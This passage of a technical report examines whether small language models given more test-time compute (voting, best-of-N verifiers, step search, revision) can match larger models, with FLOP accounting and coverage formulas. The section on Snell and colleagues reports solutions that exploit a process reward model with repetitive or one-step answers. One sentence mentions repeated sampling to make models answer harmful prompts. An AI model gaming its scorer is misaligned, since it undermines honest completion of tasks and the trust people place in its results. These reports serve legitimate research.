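# Test-time compute as a substitute for model size

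## What test-time compute is and what it means to match a larger model

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a language model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Developers often get better answers by training a larger model on more text. They can also leave the trained model unchanged and have it do more work on each question, such as writing out its reasoning or making several attempts and comparing them. Some researchers claim that a small model used this way can match a much larger model that answers once, with no search, voting or selection. Whether that is true depends heavily on what "match" means and which resources are counted.

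### What a larger model costs

Mechanically, a language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

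Training sets a model's parameters. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the parameters stay fixed. In this report, a "small" model has up to about 14 billion parameters.

A larger model takes more compute per token because each token passes through all the parameters. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that running a model with N parameters takes roughly 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. Training takes about three times as many, or 6N, because it adds a backward pass to compute how each parameter contributed to the error. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models,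 breaks down this count for one layer with n parameters: 2n to compute the layer's output, 2n to pass the error signal back to the previous layer, and 2n to compute how the layer's own parameters should change.

Suppose developers train two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on 10 trillion tokens each. By the rule, training takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for the small model and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for the large one. A 500-token answer takes 7 × 10¹² FLOPs from the small model and 7 × 10¹³ from the large one, so the small model can write ten such answers with the compute the large model uses for one.

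The 2N rule is inaccurate in two ways that matter later. It leaves out the computation a model needs to look back over the text already written, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this computation equals 2N once the text is about twelve times as long as the model's internal width. At a width of 4,096, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this happens at around 49,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore the term because they mostly worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, but it can't be ignored for a model that reasons at great length. Neither can the growth of the KV cache, the memory that holds the processed text.

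The other exception is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, counts only the active parameters. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, one of the models in Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty's *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. It therefore needs less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, but it still needs enough memory to hold all 235 billion.

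### Four ways to spend more on an answer

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. One of them goes roughly like this. Tina brings three 12-packs of soda to a party of six. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. How many cans remain?

The answer is 14, since 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and 36 cans minus 22 is 14. The worked solution printed in the paper gives 11 because it includes an extra 3 in the sum. Language models make similar mistakes, so 11 can serve as the tempting wrong answer.

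The simplest way to use more test-time compute is a longer chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A model that answers immediately must do all the arithmetic in the few passes that produce the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples before the question, so that the model wrote out its own steps the same way. On the soda problem, it would write 36, then 9, 8 and 5, then 22, and each step could use the numbers already written. Sixty tokens of working take about thirty times as much compute as a two-token answer. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length by default and often recheck their work. Such a model may well write 25, notice the stray 3, and redo the sum. This rechecking can run to thousands of tokens.

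Voting takes several complete attempts and keeps the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hunch that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. If five attempts at the soda problem end in 14, 11, 14, 22 and 14, the vote returns 14. Voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. If it reaches 14 on 30% of tries and no single wrong answer on more than 10%, 14 will win given enough tries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that accuracy rises steadily with the number of attempts, though that can't hold for every question. If the model habitually trips on the stray 3 and answers 11 on 40% of tries, more votes only make 11 more certain to win. Voting also needs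 answers that can be counted, as Wang and colleagues note, so it doesn't suit essays, since two on the same subject will almost never match.

Best-of-N replaces the vote with a verifier. The model writes N solutions, the verifier scores each one, and the solution with the highest score is selected. A verifier can be anything that evaluates candidate answers, such as a test suite for a computer program, a proof checker, or another language model. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier by having a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution by whether its final number matched the answer key, and training a second model to predict the label. A good verifier can pick out the correct answer, 14, even if it appears only once in a hundred tries, whereas a vote would miss it.

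The soda problem also shows how a verifier can go wrong. Under the published key, a solution that ends in 14 would count as a mistake and the one with the stray 3 as correct. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors this serious. Even when the key is right, some solutions reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the verifier learns to score those highly too.

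A search over steps evaluates solutions before they are finished. The model proposes a few possible next steps, something scores them, and the search continues from the best. For Tina's party, the opening candidates might be 3 × 12 = 36 and 3 + 12 = 15, and the search drops the 15. Later the candidates might be 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and 9 + 8 + 5 + 3 = 25, and a scorer that detects the extra 3 stops the error before later steps use it. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), the language model itself rated partial solutions as sure, maybe or impossible, and the search kept the best five at each step. Other systems use a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution.

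Proposing and scoring partial solutions takes many model calls. The *Tree of Thoughts* experiments included a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 partial solutions visited per puzzle, with four model calls at each, for a total of about 280 calls.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes all test-time compute methods in terms of a proposer, which writes candidate answers, and a verifier, which chooses among them. Extra compute can go to either. For instance, a model that revises its earlier answer is a better proposer, and a verifier can then choose among the revisions. Real systems combine these methods.

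### Five senses of "match"

Suppose a small model with extra test-time compute scores as well on a test as a large model that answers once. This could mean any of the following:

1. The same accuracy at any cost. Nobody limits the tokens. A result of this kind establishes that the right answers are within the small model's reach, and leaves open whether anyone would want to pay for them.
2. The same accuracy at equal inference FLOPs. The 7-billion model gets ten answers for each one from the 70-billion model, and the verifier's work has to come out of the same budget.
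3. The same accuracy at equal training plus inference FLOPs. The small model also gets credit for its cheaper training, spread over all the questions that it will ever answer.
4. The same accuracy for equal dollars. What counts is the bill, whether from a provider that charges by the token or from the owner of rented chips.
5. The same accuracy on the same hardware in the same time. Memory and waiting now count as well as arithmetic.

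The later sections check each result against this list, because a model that matches a larger one in one sense often fails to in another. If the 7-billion model needs a hundred attempts to equal one answer from the 70-billion model, it matches the larger model if compute is unlimited, but it uses ten times as much inference compute.

The same hundred attempts may still use less total compute than the larger model once training is included. Training the small model took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ fewer FLOPs. If each model will answer a billion questions, that difference is enough for 540 extra answers per question, on top of the ten that inference alone allows. If each will answer a trillion, it is enough for about half an extra answer per question. Whether the small model can match the larger one at equal total compute therefore depends on how heavily people will use the model. Snell and colleagues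 give a formula for this, which this report covers with their experiment.

What it means to match a larger model also depends on how the small model was trained. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists overtraining among the ways to trade one kind of compute for the other. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than would make the most efficient use of the training compute, in order to get a model that takes less compute to run. A model's size therefore indicates how much compute it uses per token but very little about how much was used to train it. By the 6N rule, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text as a 70-billion-parameter model took just as much compute to train.

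Price and running time track FLOPs only loosely. Providers set prices for their own reasons and change them. For time, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish total tokens, which measure computation, from sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another. Ten 500-token attempts generated in parallel use 5,000 total tokens but only 500 sequential ones, so with enough hardware they take about as long as a single attempt. A single 5,000-token chain of thought uses the same total but takes roughly ten times as long. Most of this advantage disappears on a laptop that can't run ten attempts at once.

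Comparisons also differ in what they allow the large model to do. In many, it answers once while the small model gets every form of help. That is fair if the question is whether a small model with extra test-time compute can replace a large model as it is usually used. But the large model can also use voting and search, and the small model has to meet a much higher standard when a study allows this.

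### The tests

Four tests recur in this literature. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH-500 as 500 competition-style problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The selection comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study of feedback on individual solution steps. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest for high-school students, with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. Hidden test cases check whether a program is correct. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with one agreed answer each, and measures knowledge more than reasoning.

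By late 2026, MATH-500 and AIME are too easy to separate the most capable models. Researchers still use them. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), for example, samples four answers for each MATH-500 problem and 32 for each AIME 2026 problem. Repeated sampling makes sense for AIME because each of its 30 problems is worth more than three percentage points. LiveCodeBench's difficulty depends on which months' problems a study includes. SimpleQA is much easier when the model can search the web, so it tests stored knowledge only when search is off.

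An easy test makes a small model look closer to a large one than it is. If the large model already gets nearly everything right, it has almost no room to score higher, so the small model can close the gap with extra test-time compute. Older comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the large models of the time still failed often, but their results describe older models.

### Why the question matters without a training budget

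Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that compute alone for a leading training run costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and may cost more than a billion by 2027. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second would take about 40,000 years to do that much computation.

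Inference compute can be bought in much smaller amounts than training compute. A university group or a hobbyist can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may run, and spend heavily on the few questions that matter and very little on the rest. Snell and colleagues similarly suggested that small models on people's own devices might replace models in data centres. To the extent that this works, people can spend money on inference to get some of the capabilities that used to require more training. This includes people who would misuse those capabilities, and training-compute thresholds, the legal cut-offs that count only training FLOPs, would not account for the added inference.

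Running a small model with more test-time compute still relies on money spent on training. Someone had to train the open-weight model, and some of the best small ones learned from the outputs of a much larger model, which someone also had to pay for.

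## Repeated sampling and the problem of choosing the right answer

The simplest method for someone with an open-weight model and no training budget is to ask the model the same question many times. This works only if at least one attempt is correct and something can then pick it out. More attempts reliably raise the chance of getting a correct answer, but they help much less with picking it out. Several of the best-known results measure only whether any attempt was correct.

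### Coverage on one problem

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time, it fails on all of k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 2% of being correct, 46 attempts include a correct answer 60% of the time, and 100 attempts do so 87% of the time. More attempts don't help if p = 0, and they help little if p is very small. An even chance of getting at least one correct answer takes about 0.7/p attempts, which is 35 at p = 2% and 700,000 if p is one in a million.

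Averaged over a set of problems, this chance is the coverage, or pass@k. Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers have to estimate coverage from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models, drew n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

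pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

Putting c/n into the first formula in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose p is 50%, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and someone estimates it from two attempts. A quarter of the time both attempts fail, and either method gives 0%. Another quarter of the time both succeed, and either method gives 100%. In the remaining half, one attempt succeeds, and this shortcut gives 75% while the estimator gives 100%. The shortcut therefore averages 62.5%, while the estimator averages the correct 75%. The estimator only works when n is at least k, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so any coverage figure for more attempts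 than the researchers drew is an extrapolation.

### Coverage over many problems

Average coverage over a whole test climbs more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests. HumanEval, the test Chen and colleagues created, has 164 hand-written Python problems, and their paper shows three of them with the success rate of the 12-billion-parameter Codex. Its code passes the tests on 90% of attempts when the task is to add 1 to every number in a list, 17% when it is to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% when it is to unscramble a string. These rates average 36%. If every problem had p = 36%, ten attempts would bring coverage to 99%. With the actual rates, ten attempts bring coverage to about 100%, 84% and 5%, for an average of 63%. Another ninety attempts raise the average only to 80%, because almost all of the remaining failures are on the third problem.

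The same thing happens on real test sets. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines 128 problems from MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, solves 27% of them on an average attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Switching to a different small model doesn't help much, since Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same ones.

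Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average across problems often falls only as a power of k. This depends on how many problems have a success rate, p, close to zero. They found that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the average failure rate eventually shrinks like k^(−b). For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), so doubling the attempts roughly halves the failures. A larger share of very hard problems makes b smaller and progress slower. At b = 0.3, halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

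Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models, a family of small open-weight models. They also explain why one model was an exception in a study of repeated attempts to get models to answer harmful prompts. Its failure curve fell faster than any power law because the model answered every prompt within the sampling budget, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the average decline.

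### Picking one answer

A user who samples many answers still has to choose one, and Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost in that choice. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt. When they drew 100 attempts and kept one that passed the problem's unit tests, it solved 77.5%. When they instead kept the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. They also used the unit tests for grading, so reaching 77.5% requires access to the tests that determine whether an answer is correct.

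Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to choose among sampled solutions without an answer key. They took two models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and trained both on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The large model answered each test problem once, while the small one wrote 100 solutions to each. A verifier of the same size as the small model then picked the solution it scored highest. With the verifier, the small model scored slightly higher than the large one. Cobbe and colleagues describe the improvement from verification as about the same as that from a thirtyfold increase in model size.

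The smaller models match the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy but use more inference compute. By the 2N rule, writing and scoring 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much arithmetic as writing one solution of the same length with the larger model. The verifier also needed many labelled problems and gave no benefit when the training set was small. Accuracy peaked at around 400 solutions per problem, then declined as sampling produced more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Taking a vote among the verifier's highest-rated solutions helped a little, and with 100 solutions it worked best among the top three to five.

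Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues rather than checking the solution thoroughly. Their verifier scored the solution after every token. A later section covers the models that researchers have since trained to score each step.

Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their single-answer results that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A verifier raised the model's accuracy from 68.2% to 81.5%, but the larger gain, from 44.6% to 68.2%, came from training on synthetic problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, a much stronger model. The small model's improvement therefore depended more on the compute used to train GPT-3.5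 than on its own test-time compute.

### Ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) pushed repeated sampling much further. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each problem in four tests: samples of 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 formal mathematics problems from MiniF2F, and programming contest problems from CodeContests. On a fifth test, SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to fix real bugs in software projects, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a lower-cost but not small model, 250 attempts per bug. All three models did worse than GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts their coverage exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

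Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, and Pythia-160M went from solving 0.27% of MATH problems to 57%. But none of the Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. In principle, a model that gives every text some probability will eventually produce every correct program, but here p was too close to zero for that to matter in practice.

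They also compared the two Llama models at equal inference FLOPs. The 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model on MiniF2F, GSM8K and MATH, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests. So whether a smaller model does better depends on the task, even before anyone has to choose an answer.

"Large Language Monkeys" tested three ways of choosing an answer from repeated attempts: majority voting, picking the solution with the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that gained the most raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts.

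Voting levels off because, as in the soda problem, more votes can't change the most common answer once it is clear. The reward model could in principle have found the rare correct solutions, and valid ones did exist. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K solutions that ended in the right number, and over 90% had sound reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved. They didn't check Pythia-160M's solutions on MATH this way, and some of its 57% is presumably luck, since it had 10,000 tries at questions that often have a short numerical answer.

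A coverage curve is good evidence that a model can produce a right answer, but it doesn't show that a user would get that answer, because the researchers used the answer key to draw it. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, whose experiments a later section covers, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat coverage as an upper bound to calculate afterwards, not as a method one could deploy.

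In the most quoted result of Brown and colleagues, coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best existing system solved 43% with one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 43% system was graded on a single fix, whereas the 56% counts a bug as solved if any of the 250 fixes passes the benchmark's tests. Their price comparison also gives credit if any attempt passes. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The saving is real for a team that already has those tests, but a team without them would have no sure way to choose among the five candidate fixes.

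### The cap set by an imperfect verifier

Most verifiers lie somewhere between an answer key and a vote. They accept most right answers and also some wrong ones. Suppose the user keeps drawing attempts until the verifier accepts one. Let t be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On any attempt, the model produces a right answer that gets through with probability pt, and a wrong answer that gets through with probability (1 − p)f. The accepted answer is therefore right with probability

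pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones (t = 1, f = 5%), a model with p = 2% stops at 29% accuracy however much compute it gets, while a model with p = 60% reaches 97%. The weak model writes 49 wrong answers for every right one, so the verifier accepts between two and three wrong answers for each right one. To bring the weak model up to the 60% that the strong one achieves by answering once, f would have to be below 1.4%.

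Iyengar gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts, when the user picks at random among the accepted answers. For the weak model above it gives the following:

| Attempts | Coverage | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 36% |
| 46 | 60% | 28% | 68% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 71% |

In the remaining cases, the verifier accepts nothing. At ten attempts, the user gets a right answer almost as often as with a perfect verifier. Beyond about 46 attempts, further attempts add almost nothing to the last two columns, while coverage keeps rising.

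Best-of-N has a different cap. As N grows, its accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those the verifier scores highest. That share may be higher or lower than among accepted answers in general. If wrong answers are more common at the very top of the scores than just below it, accuracy peaks and then falls, which would explain the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 solutions.

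### Weak models and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the cap on real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. HumanEval has only 7.7 tests per problem on average, and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, also has limited tests. Stroebl and colleagues used these original tests as the verifier, then used much more thorough tests written by other researchers to judge whether a program was really correct. For each model, they sampled at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

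One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o by resampling until a program passed, even with unlimited compute.

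The paper also describes a simplified case, using values measured for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval. The model solves easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, on 87% of attempts, and hard ones on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the formula above caps accuracy at 96% on the easy problems and 37% on the hard ones, or 72% overall. Redrawing therefore improves on the 56% accuracy of a single attempt but stops well short of full coverage.

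Repeated sampling can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. If the penalty is four times the value, a program is worth accepting only when it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Most easy problems get a passing program within the first few attempts, so further attempts go to the hard ones, where most programs that pass are wrong. At this penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even though they didn't count the compute used. With smaller penalties, some models did better with many more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues say they couldn't explain why the models differed so much. They don't claim to know what penalty is realistic for any particular use.

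It is less clear that weak models' mistakes are harder to catch. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share rises as p falls, even when f is the same for every model, because a weak model writes more wrong programs. Iyengar repeated the comparison on three sets of programming problems and reports that f itself rises with the model's ability, so a stronger model's wrong programs are accepted more often. For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar attributes this to how the acceptance threshold is chosen. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports this. It found that weak models can nearly match stronger ones when both use the same verifier, and that the gains are largest for weak-to-medium models, because the verifier catches most of their errors and still recognises a fair share of their correct answers. The cap remains, but the example above,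 which assumed f = 5% for both models, probably slightly understated how well the weak one would do.

Better verifiers would raise the cap, and one way to build them is to combine several poor ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) did this with models of about 8 billion parameters and came within 1.6% of a 70-billion-parameter model that used majority voting, a harder standard than a large model answering once. Combining verifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, and a larger panel would mostly repeat the error. A later section covers tasks where such judges are the only verifiers available.

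### Proof checkers and full test suites

Formal proofs are the best case for repeated sampling. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. This makes f zero, so the cap is 100% for any p above zero, and the user gets a correct proof with probability 1 − (1 − pt)^k. If the checker sometimes runs out of time on a correct proof, t is below 1 and the user needs more attempts, but no wrong proof gets through. So when Llama-3-8B-Instruct overtook GPT-4o's single attempt on MiniF2F through repeated sampling, a user could have relied on the checker to pick out the correct proofs. Someone still has to state the problem correctly in Lean, because the checker can't detect a formal statement that differs from the question the user meant to ask.

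A test suite comes close to this when it is thorough enough to make f very small. But even good suites have faults. In CodeContests, Brown and colleagues found that 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected some of the dataset's own correct solutions, often because the tests accepted only one output where several were valid. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. Wrongly rejecting correct programs lowers t, which mostly means more attempts are needed if f is close to zero, but also lowers the cap if f is larger.

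The tests also have to exist before the program does. A programmer replacing a slow function with a faster one can test the new version against the old on thousands of inputs, which is nearly as good as having a proof checker. But someone who describes a new function in one sentence has no tests. Stroebl and colleagues expect that in practice models would have to write many of the tests, and they left open how well that works. A model that misread the request when writing the program may well misread it again when writing the tests.

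## Experiments that hold total compute equal

A developer who trains a small model instead of a large one can use the saved compute for extra attempts at each question. How many each question gets depends on how many questions people ask the model, as in the earlier example of a billion or a trillion questions.

### The exchange rate

Snell and colleagues give a formula for two models that learn from the same text. The small model has N parameters and the large one has M times as many. Both train on Dp tokens. Di is the number of tokens the large model would generate over its whole life if it answered every question once. By the 6N and 2N rules, the large model's training and inference together take

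6MN·Dp + 2MN·Di

FLOPs. Training the small model takes 6N·Dp of these, which leaves

6(M − 1)N·Dp + 2MN·Di

for inference. If the small model also answered every question once, at the same length, it would use only 2N·Di. Dividing by this gives its allowance, the number of times its usual inference that it can afford:

M + 3(M − 1)(Dp/Di)

The M comes from the small model using fewer FLOPs per generated token, and the rest comes from it using fewer FLOPs in training. The 3 appears because training on a token takes three times as many FLOPs as generating one.

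For M = 14, the allowance is about 404 if Di is a tenth of Dp, 53 if the two are equal, and 18 if Di is ten times Dp. It never falls below 14, however heavily the model is used. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens generates 100 billion tokens a day, Di equals Dp after 100 days, so a popular model soon reaches the low end of this range.

The formula keeps the amount of training text fixed. A developer with 14 times the compute would normally spend some of it on more text as well as more parameters, and would probably get a better model than by adding parameters alone. Snell and colleagues leave that case to later work.

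### Early estimates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured a similar trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns by playing itself and searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. He then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute, down to the minimum of one position. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training. His explanation for why it takes less at all is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position.

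Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, repeated the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which search substitutes for training changes with the level of play. For weak agents, cutting training compute tenfold required about 40 times as much search. Close to perfect play, training could no longer replace search, because a larger network couldn't reach that level without it.

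They also gathered results on language models and estimated that, for most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, a developer could save about 90% of training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. Where a program can check answers with little compute, as with code and formal proofs, they thought that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

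The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a later check on the estimate for ordinary language tasks. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs needed 111,300. The first model used about 14 times as many tokens, but the difference in inference compute was probably smaller, since models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and use less compute per token.

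Trades at these rates reduce total compute only if people rarely use the model. If a developer cuts training compute to a tenth and each answer then takes ten times as much compute, the total falls only when the original model would have used less than a tenth of its training compute on answers. If each answer takes a hundred times as much, the limit is below 1% of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson note that widely used models often use far more compute for inference than for training. They therefore expected companies to sell versions that use little compute per answer, and to keep inference-heavy versions for their own work or a few customers.

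### PaLM 2 against a model fourteen times larger

In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested how well test-time compute substitutes for model size, using Google's language model PaLM 2-S* on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They gave the model extra test-time compute in two ways and compared the results with those of a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once.

One method was a search guided by a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The researchers first tried to train this model on steps from GPT-4's solutions that people had labelled as right or wrong, but PaLM 2 easily produced bad solutions that it rated highly. So they made their own labels by having PaLM 2 write 16 endings from each step of a sampled solution. The label for a step was the share of its endings that reached the right answer.

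Snell and colleagues' main search method, beam search, samples a batch of opening steps, keeps the highest-scoring quarter, draws four next steps from each of those, and repeats. It did much better than best-of-N with a small budget but often did worse with larger budgets, which went up to 256 solutions. Another version generated up to three more steps before scoring each step, and it generally did worst with equal compute. They attribute the poor results to solutions that exploit the scorer. Some ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

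The other method was revision. Asking a model to correct itself had achieved little, so the researchers trained PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They placed the wrong answer most similar in wording to the right one just before it, which encouraged the model to edit its attempt instead of starting again. The revised answers improved over long chains, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote had to choose among all the answers in the chain. With this selection, a chain of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts.

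The best method depended on how hard the question was for PaLM 2-S*. The model answered each question 2,048 times, and the questions were sorted into fifths by the share of answers that were correct. On the easiest two fifths, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while on the next two it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress. One long chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, and several shorter chains worked best on harder ones. Choosing the best method for each fifth let the model beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 revised answers instead of 256 independent ones.

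Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with the larger model at Di/Dp ratios of 0.16, 0.79 and 22, which by the formula let PaLM 2-S* use about 258, 63 and 16 times its usual inference compute. PaLM 2-S* generally did better on the easier questions and when the ratio was low. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and on more of the difficult ones as the ratio rose. In the second-hardest fifth, either model could do better, depending on the ratio.

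This comparison leaves out several uses of compute. Snell and colleagues didn't count the 2,048 answers used to judge difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget. They say that this would be a problem in a real product and suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly. They also measured budgets in sampled answers, which leaves out the verifier's work. Their verifiers were versions of PaLM 2-S*, so reading an answer would take roughly as much arithmetic as writing one. Counting that work would cut the allowance of 16 to about eight. The small model also had special training for revision and checking, while the larger one had no such training and didn't use voting or search.

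Sorting the questions by the small model's success rate also skews the results for the hardest and easiest questions. The hardest fifth consists of the questions PaLM 2-S* almost never gets right, so a different model of any size is likely to do relatively well there. The easiest fifth favours PaLM 2-S* because it consists of the questions that model gets right most often.

The broad pattern is still plausible because repeated sampling also helps most when the success rate is already well above zero. But the exact crossover points are specific to a 2023 model that needed special training to correct itself. Snell and colleagues expected later models to have that ability from the start, and reasoning models now do much of this self-correction by default.

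### Llemma at equal inference compute

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) held only inference compute equal in *Inference Scaling Laws*, so their comparison left out the training compute that small models save. They looked for the model size and method that made the fewest errors for a given number of FLOPs per question.

On GSM8K they used Pythia models of different sizes and weighted voting, in which a reward model's score determines how much each answer counts. With little compute, small models did best. As the budget grew, their accuracy levelled off and larger models overtook them. Wu and colleagues fitted this equation to the results, where C is the number of FLOPs per question and N is the best number of parameters:

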